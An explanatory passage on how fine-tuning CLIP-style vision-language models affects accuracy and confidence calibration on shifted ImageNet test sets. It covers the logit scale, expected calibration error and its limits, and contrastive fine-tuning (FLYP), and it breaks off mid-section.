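# Fine-tuning vision-language models so that both accuracy and confidence hold up on shifted data

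## What do fine-tuning, distribution shift and calibration mean for a vision-language model?

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text and can relate what a picture shows to what a phrase describes. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021. Given the class names in words, CLIP can sort images into classes that nobody trained it to recognise, and it attaches a probability to each answer. Developers often fine-tune such a model, which means they continue to train it on labelled images from a single task. Fine-tuning raises accuracy on that task, but it also tends to make the model overconfident. Its probabilities are then higher than its success rate, especially on images that look different from the training set. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to fine-tune a model so that it stays accurate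 on such images and its probabilities stay close to its success rate.

### From similarity to confidence

CLIP contains two neural networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns text into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP rescales both vectors to length one and takes their dot product. The result is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

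Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step they computed the similarity of every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs. The training loss favored high similarity for the true pairs and low similarity for the mismatched ones. In effect, the model had to pick the right caption for each image out of 32,768, and the right image for each caption.

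CLIP turns similarities into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Similarities only range from −1 to 1, which is too narrow for a softmax over many options. With 32,768 captions, one with a similarity of 1 would get a probability of only about 0.0002, even if all the others had a similarity of −1. CLIP therefore multiplies every similarity by one number, the logit scale, before the softmax, and the products are called logits. Radford and colleagues let training adjust this scale, starting it at about 14 and capping it at 100 because training became unstable without a cap.

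The same machinery can classify images without further training, which is why researchers call it zero-shot classification. The user writes a text prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector. For an image vector $x$, class vectors $w_1,\dots,w_K$ and logit scale $s$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\bigl(s\cos(x,w_i)\bigr)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\bigl(s\cos(x,w_j)\bigr)}.$$

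Some papers, such as *Knowledge-Aware Prompt Tuning for Generalizable Vision-Language Models* (2023), instead divide by a temperature $\tau=1/s$, which is equivalent. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

The best of the original CLIP models reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes, without using any of its training images. The wording of the prompts contributed to this. A bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the bird), and using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the text vectors of 80 templates raised it by another 3.5 points.

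The logit scale has a large effect on confidence. Suppose there are two classes and an image has similarity 0.30 with one and 0.25 with the other. At scale 100, the logits are 30 and 25, and the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or about 0.993. At scale 50, the logits are 15 and 12.5, and the confidence is about 0.924. At the initial training scale of 14, it would be about 0.67. The predicted class is the same each time, so accuracy does not change. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, adjusts only the logit scale after training.

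Confidence also depends on the number of classes. If an image has similarity 0.30 to its top class and 0.20 to every other class, then at scale 100 the confidence is 0.957 with 1,000 classes and 0.991 with 200.

A model used this way, with its pretrained weights unchanged, is called a zero-shot model. Standard fine-tuning replaces the text-derived class vectors with a trainable linear classifier and trains it together with the image encoder. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Contrastive fine-tuning keeps both encoders and the pretraining loss, and uses captions built from the class names.

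### Same classes, different images

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same kind of source as the fine-tuning set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from elsewhere, and the term needs narrowing before anyone can test a model on them. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, the paper that introduced the fine-tuning method CaRot, assume covariate shift. Under this assumption the classes stay the same, and so does the rule that links an image $X$ to its label $Y$, but the mix of images changes:

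$$P_{\text{ID}}(Y\mid X)=P_{\text{OOD}}(Y\mid X),\qquad P_{\text{ID}}(X)\neq P_{\text{OOD}}(X).$$

A pencil drawing of a goldfish still belongs to the class "goldfish", although a model fine-tuned on photographs may never have been trained on such a drawing. Other research uses "out-of-distribution" for images of classes that are new to the model, for which it should give low confidence to every known class. That is a separate problem with its own test sets.

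In most of the experiments on CLIP, ImageNet is the ID dataset. It has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 for testing, by the count in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025). Researchers fine-tune on the training images and then measure the model on the ID test images and on these OOD sets:

| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes covered | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | New photos from a repeat of ImageNet's collection process |
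| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Photos chosen because a standard classifier fails on them |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 113 | Objects photographed at varied angles and against varied backgrounds |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 per corruption and severity | 1,000 | Artificial noise, blur, weather and digital damage |

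ImageNet-C is a synthetic shift and the other five are natural ones, since their images exist as photographs or artworks in their own right.

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of the natural shifts. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original data-collection procedure as closely as they could, yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of classifiers. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images, because keeping only the easiest candidate images restored the old accuracies almost exactly. A later reanalysis, which Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) cite in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, corrected for biases in how the new images were selected and found a drop of only 3.6 points.

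Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues also built ImageNet-R, a set of renditions, such as drawings, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photos, so the renditions differ from the training data. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photos from the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. ImageNet-Sketch is a similar test made up of sketches. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) describes running image searches for "sketch of" each class name, cleaning the results by hand, and adding flipped or rotated copies where a class had fewer than 50 usable pictures. The two sets overlap because ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. Oh and colleagues average OOD accuracy and calibration over the five natural sets, so drawings have more weight in those averages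 than the one-fifth that ImageNet-Sketch alone would give them.

A poor calibration figure on ImageNet-A is partly a product of how the photos were chosen. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photos for 200 classes and discarded any that their ResNet-50 classifiers got right on any of ten crops. They also discarded photos for which either classifier gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They estimate that people can still label about 90% of the remaining photos, while DenseNet-121, which wasn't used in the selection, labelled about 2% correctly. Because of this selection, a model that makes the same mistakes as ResNet-50 has an accuracy close to zero, and nearly all of its confidence counts as overconfidence.

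Crowd workers used a phone app to take the 50,000 pictures of objects in ObjectNet. Only 113 of its 313 categories match ImageNet classes, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 images in them. Classifiers performed some 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticizes the original test for using whole cluttered scenes instead of the object alone, which makes finding the right object part of the task.

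*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation photos. The photos are otherwise unchanged, so comparing ImageNet-C results with ID results isolates the effect of the shift better than most shifted test sets do. Some papers average over all five severities and others, such as *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, use only the most severe, so their results aren't directly comparable.

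The sets with fewer classes have a similar problem. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) restricts predictions on ImageNet-R to the 200 classes that occur there. This is reasonable, but having fewer options raises softmax confidence, as calculated above, and usually accuracy too. Two papers can therefore report different calibration for the same model if only one of them excludes the other 800 ImageNet classes.

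### What calibration measures

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should rely on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about what lies ahead. A user who acts on every prediction above a confidence threshold such as 0.9 needs calibration, because the threshold only limits errors if predictions at 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. They also need accuracy, because a calibrated but weak model would rarely reach the threshold, leaving the user to check nearly every case by hand.

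For a predicted class $\hat{Y}$ with confidence $\hat{P}$, perfect calibration means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y\mid \hat{P}=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p\in[0,1].$$

Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Nobody can check this exactly on a finite test set, since few predictions share precisely the same confidence. The usual estimate sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, often of equal width. It then compares the accuracy in each bin $B_m$ with the mean confidence there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

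$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

For example, 100 images might fall into two bins. The first has 60 images with a mean confidence of 0.95, and the model gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.80. The second has 40 images with a mean confidence of 0.55, and the model gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Over all 100 images, the mean confidence is 0.79 and the accuracy is 0.72, a difference of only 0.07. This difference is smaller than the ECE because the model is overconfident in the first bin and slightly underconfident in the second, so the two gaps partly cancel.

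A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. In the example, the bin at 0.95 is well below the diagonal and the bin at 0.55 is slightly above it. The diagram thus shows the direction of the error and the confidence at which it occurs, which a single ECE value does not. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. Guo and colleagues printed a histogram of confidences next to the diagram for two of their networks.

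The ECE of zero-shot CLIP depends on the model and on how people use it. Training fits the logit scale to matching captions in large batches, and that scale may not suit a list of 1,000 class names. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found CLIP well calibrated, based mainly on models trained on OpenAI's own data. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers and got a more mixed result. Models trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION, an open collection of web images with captions, were much worse calibrated than ordinary classifiers. In tests on five models, using a single prompt template instead of the set of 80 lowered both accuracy and calibration error.

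### Where ECE falls short

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Merging the two bins in the example would lower the ECE from 0.11 to 0.07 without any change in the model. Very narrow bins can raise the ECE because each holds few images. The accuracy on ten images at confidence 0.85 can only be a multiple of 0.1, so the gap is at least 0.05 even for a perfectly calibrated model. ECEs from different papers can be safely compared only if the papers use the same binning.

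Errors can also cancel inside a bin, and finer bins do not always help. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.85 to each of 100 images, 50 of animals and 50 of tools, and classifies all the animals and 35 of the tools correctly. Its overall accuracy is 0.85 and its ECE is zero, but its accuracy on tools is only 0.70. This matters under covariate shift, which changes the mix of images. On a new set of 80 tools and 20 animals, with the same confidence and the same accuracy on each type, the model would have an overall accuracy of 0.76 and an ECE of 0.09.

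Finally, ECE in this form measures calibration only for the top class. A model that gives 0.6 to "Persian cat" and 0.4 to "lynx" gets the same score as one that gives 0.6 to "Persian cat" and spreads the rest over 999 other classes, although the runner-up may matter a good deal to the user. *VOLTA* (2026) lists tools that address some of these weaknesses, including Calzone, a Python package that offers error bars on reliability diagrams, calibration errors for each class and a choice of binning schemes.

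A model can also have a low ECE without being useful. On a test set with equally many images from 1,000 classes, a model that gave every class a probability of 0.001 would have an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 0.1%. Many papers therefore add a score that is computed without bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) averages the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. As Guo and colleagues note, its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The Brier score averages the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest.

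The two-class example from CLIP shows how NLL penalizes overconfidence. At scale 100, the loss is 0.007 for a right prediction and 5.01 for a wrong one, while at scale 50 the losses are 0.08 and 2.58. The higher scale gives a lower average loss only if the model is right on more than about 97% of such images. The Brier score penalizes extreme mistakes less, since its loss on a single image is at most 2. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* used both scores to check that its findings did not depend on ECE. Neither score can replace ECE, because both also improve when accuracy rises, so a better score does not necessarily mean better calibration. A decomposition of the Brier score can separate the two effects.

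## What happens to a model's confidence when it is fine-tuned?

Standard fine-tuning on ImageNet roughly triples CLIP's average ECE on shifted images, while its average accuracy on them hardly changes. Oh and colleagues measured this on ViT-B/16, a base-sized CLIP image encoder, by comparing the zero-shot model with several fine-tuned versions, three of which use cross-entropy.

### Three ways to fine-tune with cross-entropy

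For standard fine-tuning, Oh and colleagues used the text vectors of the class names as the linear classifier's starting weights, so training effectively began from the zero-shot model. They then trained the classifier and the image encoder together for ten epochs (passes through the training images).

LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) first trains a randomly initialized classifier for five epochs with the encoder frozen, then trains both together for another five. Training the classifier first prevents early updates from distorting the encoder's image features to fit random weights.

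Lipsum-FT adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss. Oh and colleagues describe the penalty as minimizing the "energy gap" between image and text. Energy here is a score for how well an image and a text match, so the penalty keeps the image features aligned with the text encoder while training on the labels adapts them to the task.

| ViT-B/16 | ID accuracy (%) | ID ECE | Mean OOD accuracy (%) | Mean OOD ECE |
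|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.33 | 0.0570 | 58.39 | 0.0736 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.53 | 0.0884 | 57.50 | 0.2186 |
| LP-FT | 82.47 | 0.0505 | 59.92 | 0.1468 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.30 | 0.0384 | 61.04 | 0.0914 |

Accuracy can rise while calibration gets worse, and LP-FT is the clearest case. Its OOD accuracy is 1.5 points above the zero-shot model's, but its OOD ECE is twice as high. Its ID ECE is slightly lower than the zero-shot model's, so a developer who tested only on ordinary ImageNet photos would see accuracy and calibration both improve, and would miss the worse calibration on shifted data.

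Lipsum-FT comes closest to preserving both accuracy and calibration. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is lower than the zero-shot model's on ImageNet and on two shifted sets, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, but higher on the other three shifted sets. The increase is largest on ObjectNet, from 0.0780 for the zero-shot model to 0.1315 for Lipsum-FT.

The LP-FT figures need some caution. In a separate comparison on four of the shifted sets, without ObjectNet, Oh and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 59.38% for LP-FT, but the per-set figures in their main results average 61.29% for the same four sets. The zero-shot model's 59.46% falls between the two, so whether LP-FT improves on it depends on which table is used. They also trained the encoder for five epochs in LP-FT and ten in standard fine-tuning, so some of LP-FT's lower ECE may simply come from the shorter training.

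The averages also combine two different kinds of failure. On ImageNet-Sketch, standard fine-tuning made the model much more confident but barely more accurate. Accuracy rose from 48.26% to 49.11%, while ECE rose from 0.0850 to 0.2544. Mean confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the ECE, so the zero-shot model's mean confidence was at most 0.57. After fine-tuning it was about 0.75, if overconfidence accounts for the whole ECE.

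On ImageNet-R, accuracy fell from 77.71% to 70.14% and ECE rose from 0.0541 to 0.1164. Accuracy fell by more than ECE rose, so ECE could have risen without any increase in confidence, because confidence didn't fall along with accuracy.

### Other models

Oh and colleagues repeated the zero-shot, standard and LP-FT tests with ResNet-50, a smaller convolutional encoder, and with the larger ViT-L/14.

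| Encoder | Method | ID accuracy (%) | ID ECE | Mean OOD accuracy (%) | Mean OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Zero-shot | 59.83 | 0.0624 | 42.52 | 0.0955 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard fine-tuning | 76.21 | 0.0983 | 41.97 | 0.2804 |
| ResNet-50 | LP-FT | 76.25 | 0.1042 | 41.62 | 0.3274 |
| ViT-L/14 | Zero-shot | 75.55 | 0.0590 | 70.93 | 0.0711 |
| ViT-L/14 | Standard fine-tuning or LP-FT | 85.26 | 0.0993 | 65.98 | 0.2036 |
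| ViT-L/14 | LP-FT or standard fine-tuning | 84.74 | 0.1056 | 64.11 | 0.2521 |

The last two rows have no firm labels because two tables in the paper conflict. The better row (85.26% ID accuracy) is labeled standard fine-tuning in the main text's summary table but LP-FT in the appendix's detailed table. Results for the other encoders don't show which label is right, since LP-FT has the lower OOD ECE on ViT-B/16 and the higher one on ResNet-50. Under either labeling, using the larger ViT-L/14 encoder did not prevent the damage. One method lowered its OOD accuracy by about 5 points and the other by about 7, and both roughly tripled its OOD ECE.

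LP-FT's advantage on ViT-B/16 does not carry over to ResNet-50. The highest single ECE comes from ImageNet-A, where the ResNet-50 model had an accuracy of 18.60% and an ECE of 0.5184 after LP-FT. If all of that calibration error is overconfidence, the model's mean confidence was about 0.70. ImageNet-A is an especially harsh test for this encoder because of how its photos were chosen.

Two surveys by the same group cover many more models, but their texts contradict each other on whether fine-tuning improves calibration. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu and colleagues included 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and wrote that fine-tuning tends to bring higher accuracy and "lower calibration error". In the extended version, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) included 44 such models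 and reported "increased calibration error" on all test sets.

The earlier wording is almost certainly a slip. Its heading describes the result as a trade-off between calibration and classification, and there is no trade-off if both improve. The passage then adds that some fine-tuned models were better calibrated than their zero-shot counterparts, which would hardly need saying if fine-tuning generally improved calibration. The later paper's summary of findings also lists a rise in calibration error.

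The results from Oh and colleagues agree with the later wording for shifted images, since mean OOD ECE rose with every method and encoder in the two tables above. But ECE did not rise on every test set, because LP-FT and Lipsum-FT lowered ViT-B/16's ID ECE. The size of the increase is also uncertain. The later survey calls LP-FT's increase in calibration error slight, whereas Oh and colleagues found that LP-FT doubled ViT-B/16's OOD ECE.

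### Why confidence outgrows accuracy

Minimizing cross-entropy with unlimited data would produce perfect calibration, but in practice training with it leads to overconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* attributes this miscalibration to overfitting and to models that cannot represent the true probabilities.

A case with two classes shows how overfitting does this. Let $m$ be the margin, the amount by which the logit of the predicted class exceeds the other. The confidence is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. A correct prediction has a loss of $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and a wrong one has a loss of $\log(1+e^{m})$. If the model has the same margin on every image and is right on a share $a$ of them, the average loss is

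$$L(m)=a\log(1+e^{-m})+(1-a)\log(1+e^{m}).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $1/(1+e^{-m})=a$, so the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. With 80% accuracy, the best margin is $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

Training, however, minimizes the loss on the training images, and a large network can learn to classify nearly all of them correctly. As $a$ approaches 1, the best margin grows without limit. A correct prediction with a margin of 5 has a loss of 0.0067, and doubling the margin cuts this to 0.00005 without changing the predicted class. Gradient descent therefore keeps widening margins on images the model already classifies correctly. A trainable linear classifier can do this by increasing its weights. Zero-shot CLIP cannot, because its similarities cannot exceed 1 and its logit scale is fixed after pretraining.

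The wider margins carry over to new images, where accuracy is lower. If the model is right on 99% of its training images, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.99. That is too high for test photos, where the model is right 82% of the time, and far too high for shifted images, where it is right 58% of the time. In a real network, the margins vary from image to image and are usually smaller on unfamiliar ones, so the actual gaps between confidence and accuracy are less extreme.

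Longer training should make the problem worse. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found results consistent with this when it pretrained BiT, a family of ResNet-based classifiers, for different lengths of time on the same amount of data. The models that trained for longer were more accurate but worse calibrated.

Distribution shift adds a second cause. Every update changes weights that the encoder uses for all images, including kinds missing from the training set. If the training set has photos but no drawings, an update that improves the features of photos but damages those of drawings still lowers the loss, and there are no labelled drawings to correct the damage. Features can therefore drift most for the kinds of images that the training data do not cover. This is an inference from how training works, and the evidence for it is indirect.

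Tu and colleagues measured shape bias using images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of correct answers that match the shape rather than the texture. Fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with cross-entropy lowered its shape bias from 0.473 to 0.345. For ViT-B/32, which divides the image into larger patches, shape bias fell from 0.575 to 0.401. Contrastive fine-tuning on the same photos left both values nearly unchanged, so the photos alone do not explain the drop.

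Oh and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose slightly after standard fine-tuning, even though a model that relies less on shape should do worse on sketches, which have outlines but little texture. The features clearly changed, but nobody has shown with these measurements that the change caused the overconfidence.

A fine-tuned model can be worse calibrated on images that closely resemble its training set than on images that look less like it. After standard fine-tuning, ViT-B/16 had an ECE of 0.1468 on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet, and 0.1164 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and toys. The number of classes and the difficulty of the images also affect ECE.

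### Calibration during training

Final results cannot show when a model's calibration starts to slip. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, followed one model through training and measured its accuracy and ECE at every epoch. They also recorded how far its logits had moved from those of the original CLIP. For an image with $N$ possible classes, this logit shift is

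$$z=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|P_i-\hat{P}_i\bigr|,$$

where $P_i$ is the fine-tuned model's logit for class $i$ and $\hat{P}_i$ is the original model's.

Lv and colleagues used MaPLe, a method that learns prompt vectors for both encoders and leaves the encoders' weights frozen. They trained on some of the classes in Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photos, and tested on those classes and on the remaining, unseen ones.

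At first, accuracy rose quickly, the logit shift stayed small and ECE fell, especially on the unseen classes. Accuracy on the training classes then leveled off, but the logits kept shifting, and ECE on these classes reached its minimum and began to rise. In the last epochs, accuracy stayed nearly flat on the training classes and declined on the unseen classes, while ECE and the logit shift increased markedly on both.

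As expected from the margin argument, further training mainly changes confidence once there is little accuracy left to gain. The most accurate checkpoint is therefore not necessarily the best calibrated. Stopping early might avoid some of the miscalibration, although the best time to stop can differ between familiar and unfamiliar images.

Lv and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for three stages of training. The model was fairly well calibrated at one stage, strongly overconfident at another and underconfident at a third. Overconfidence was the more severe error, but a correction that always lowers confidence would have made calibration worse at the underconfident stage. Their correction, which is based on the logit shift, can therefore raise confidence as well as lower it.

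The experiment covers one method on one dataset, and Lv and colleagues call it illustrative rather than causal. Unlike the ImageNet tests, it uses new classes instead of familiar classes in a new style, and it trains prompt vectors instead of the full encoder. But it shows that a CLIP model can become overconfident even when its encoder weights don't change.

The logit shift $z$ is only a rough guide to confidence. If all of an image's logits rise by 5, $z$ is 5 but the probabilities don't change. Raising only the top logit among 1,000 classes by 5 multiplies the odds in favor of the top class by about 148, yet $z$ is just 0.005. Lv and colleagues still found a statistical dependence between the logit shift and ECE across several methods and datasets, so such cases evidently do not dominate in practice.

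### Is zero-shot CLIP well calibrated?

Fine-tuning can only spoil good calibration if the original model has it. The favorable verdict on zero-shot CLIP rested mainly on OpenAI's models, and models pretrained on other data can do worse. The later survey by Tu and colleagues allows a comparison between models with the same encoder design, using averages over several ImageNet test sets:

| Pretraining data | ViT-B/16 accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 ECE | ViT-L/14 accuracy (%) | ViT-L/14 ECE |
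|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 61 | 0.13 | 68 | 0.17 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 64 | 0.13 | 72 | 0.11 |
| MetaCLIP, filtered | 67 | 0.09 | 76 | 0.09 |
| DFN, filtered | 70 | 0.12 | 78 | 0.07 |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 43 | 0.06 | 72 | 0.03 |
| CommonPool, filtered with CLIP | 53 | 0.11 | 75 | 0.08 |

In the same survey, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 had an accuracy of 59% and an ECE of about 0.06. The version trained on 400 million LAION pairs was slightly more accurate, but its ECE was about twice as high. The two models have the same architecture and similar accuracy, so the difference in ECE must come from the pretraining data or other details of the training.

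The effect of data quantity is less consistent. Using five times as many LAION pairs lowered ViT-L/14's ECE from 0.17 to 0.11 but left ViT-B/16's at 0.13. Improving quality by filtering CommonPool, a collection of web images with captions, raised each encoder's accuracy but also its ECE. Filtering also shrinks the dataset, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of quality and quantity.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* had found that pretraining data had almost no effect on calibration in BiT. One BiT model had an ECE of about 0.018 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. This need not conflict with the CLIP results, because the BiT models were fine-tuned on ImageNet before the test and also temperature-scaled, which removes overall over- or underconfidence. Zero-shot CLIP gets neither adjustment by default. When Tu and colleagues applied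 temperature scaling to the ViT-B/16 models in the table, the range of ECEs narrowed to 0.05–0.08. Much of the difference in calibration between pretraining datasets therefore seems to come from how well the logit scale suits the test data.

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, also found zero-shot models overconfident on ImageNet and ImageNet-R. They suggested that their result differs from the one for OpenAI's models because they used models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. Their ViT-B/16, trained on 400 million LAION pairs, had an ECE of 0.073 on ImageNet and 0.133 on ImageNet-R. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels had an ECE of 0.043 on ImageNet and 0.041 on ImageNet-R.

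Among their larger models, a zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on 2 billion LAION pairs had an ECE of 0.030 on ImageNet, lower than the 0.047 of a label-trained ViT-L/16. On ImageNet-R, CLIP had the higher ECE, at 0.094 compared with 0.037 for the label-trained model. So a zero-shot model, like a fine-tuned one, can be well calibrated on ordinary photos and overconfident on renditions.

The label-trained models also show that training on ImageNet does not always cause overconfidence under shift. Vishniakov and colleagues found them slightly underconfident on ImageNet-R, even though their last training stage used ImageNet labels. Confidence under shift evidently depends on the details of training, and standard fine-tuning of CLIP is only one way to train on ImageNet.

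The starting model affects how much fine-tuning appears to harm calibration. Oh and colleagues began with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, whose ECE on ImageNet-R rose from 0.0541 to 0.1164 after standard fine-tuning. The LAION-trained ViT-B/16 tested by Vishniakov and colleagues had a higher ECE, 0.133, without any fine-tuning.

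## Why fine-tune with the contrastive loss used in pretraining?

Standard fine-tuning turns CLIP from a model that matches images to text into an ordinary classifier. FLYP (finetune like you pretrain) keeps the matching task and the pretraining loss, and changes only the data. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) claims that this procedure gives better accuracy than more elaborate ways of fine-tuning, but does not claim that it is new.

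### How FLYP works

Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images (512 at a time for ImageNet).
2. Turn each label into a caption with a randomly chosen template. A goldfish image might get "a photo of a goldfish" in one step and "a painting of a goldfish" in another.
3. Encode the images and captions, and compute the similarity of every image with every caption in the batch.
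4. Compute the contrastive loss and use its gradient to update both encoders.

For $N$ pairs with image vectors $x_i$ and caption vectors $t_i$, all of length one, and logit scale $s$, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s\,x_i\cdot t_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s\,x_i\cdot t_j)}+\log\frac{\exp(s\,x_i\cdot t_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s\,x_j\cdot t_i)}\right].$$

The left-hand term is the image-to-text loss, which compares one image with all the captions. The right-hand term is the text-to-image loss, which compares one caption with all the images. In *StarFT*, a later fine-tuning method, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) describe training as updating the temperature, and therefore the logit scale, along with the encoders.

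After training, the model classifies images exactly as zero-shot CLIP does, but with the updated encoders.

### A batch of three pairs

Suppose a batch holds photos of a goldfish, a tench (another fish) and a teapot, with these similarities:

| | Goldfish caption | Tench caption | Teapot caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish photo | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Tench photo | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Teapot photo | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

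The image-to-text loss applies a softmax to each row of logits. At scale 100, the goldfish photo has logits of 30, 28 and 20, so its own caption gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2}+e^{-10})$, or 0.881. The loss for this photo is $-\log 0.881$, or 0.127. The tench photo also has a loss of 0.127, and the teapot photo's is close to zero, so the mean loss is 0.085.

The text-to-image loss is calculated down the columns. The tench caption has logits of 28, 29 and 20 with the three photos, so the tench photo gets a probability of only 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. The goldfish caption has a loss of 0.049 and the teapot caption has a loss near zero, so the mean is 0.121. The loss for the whole batch is 0.103, the average of the image-to-text and text-to-image means.

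The gradient for a mismatched pair is proportional to the sum of its two probabilities. For the goldfish photo and the tench caption, these are 0.119 in the row and 0.269 in the column, so the update lowers this similarity more than any other. Mismatched pairs involving the teapot all have probabilities below 0.0002 and contribute almost nothing. Each step's learning therefore depends on which easily confused classes are in the batch. If ImageNet's 1,000 classes are equally common, a batch of 512 contains about 400 of them on average, whereas cross-entropy compares each image with all 1,000.

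### Two images of one class

If a second goldfish photo replaces the tench photo, both goldfish captions fit both photos, but the formula counts only one caption as correct for each. Such collisions are common. In a random ImageNet batch of 512, about 40% of the images share their class with at least one other. In PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images with two classes, about half of any batch has the same label as a given image.

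If the two captions have the same wording, the collision does little harm. Their vectors are identical, so neither can get a probability above 0.5, and the image-to-text loss for a goldfish photo cannot fall below $\log 2$, or about 0.69. But this floor is a constant, so it does not affect the gradient. In the text-to-image loss, the first photo is the correct match for one copy of the caption, and the second photo is the correct match for the other. The combined loss for the two copies is lowest when both photos are equally similar to the caption, so in effect both are treated as correct.

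If one goldfish photo is captioned "a photo of a goldfish" and another "a painting of a goldfish", the loss is lower when each photo matches its own caption better than the other's, even though FLYP chose the wording at random.

Goyal and colleagues tried leaving same-class pairs out of the loss. This lowered accuracy on PatchCamelyon by 1.3 percentage points, and they concluded that fine-tuning should match pretraining exactly, including the collisions. But leaving the pairs out may have lowered accuracy because it removed the comparison that keeps images of one class equally similar to their caption. There was no conflict to remove, since they used a single template for PatchCamelyon and the captions within each class were identical.

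### Why is FLYP more accurate?

On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, Goyal and colleagues measured 82.6% ID accuracy and 60.2% mean OOD accuracy for FLYP. Standard fine-tuning reached 81.4% and 54.8%. LP-FT, which trains the classifier before the encoder, reached 81.8% and 60.5%, so FLYP beat it only on ID data.

On iWildCam, a set of animal photos from automatic cameras, FLYP had a macro F1 of 52.2 ID and 35.6 OOD, compared with 48.1 and 35.0 for standard fine-tuning. The OOD photos come from other cameras. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each class and gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

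FLYP differs from standard fine-tuning in several ways at once, and Goyal and colleagues changed them one at a time:

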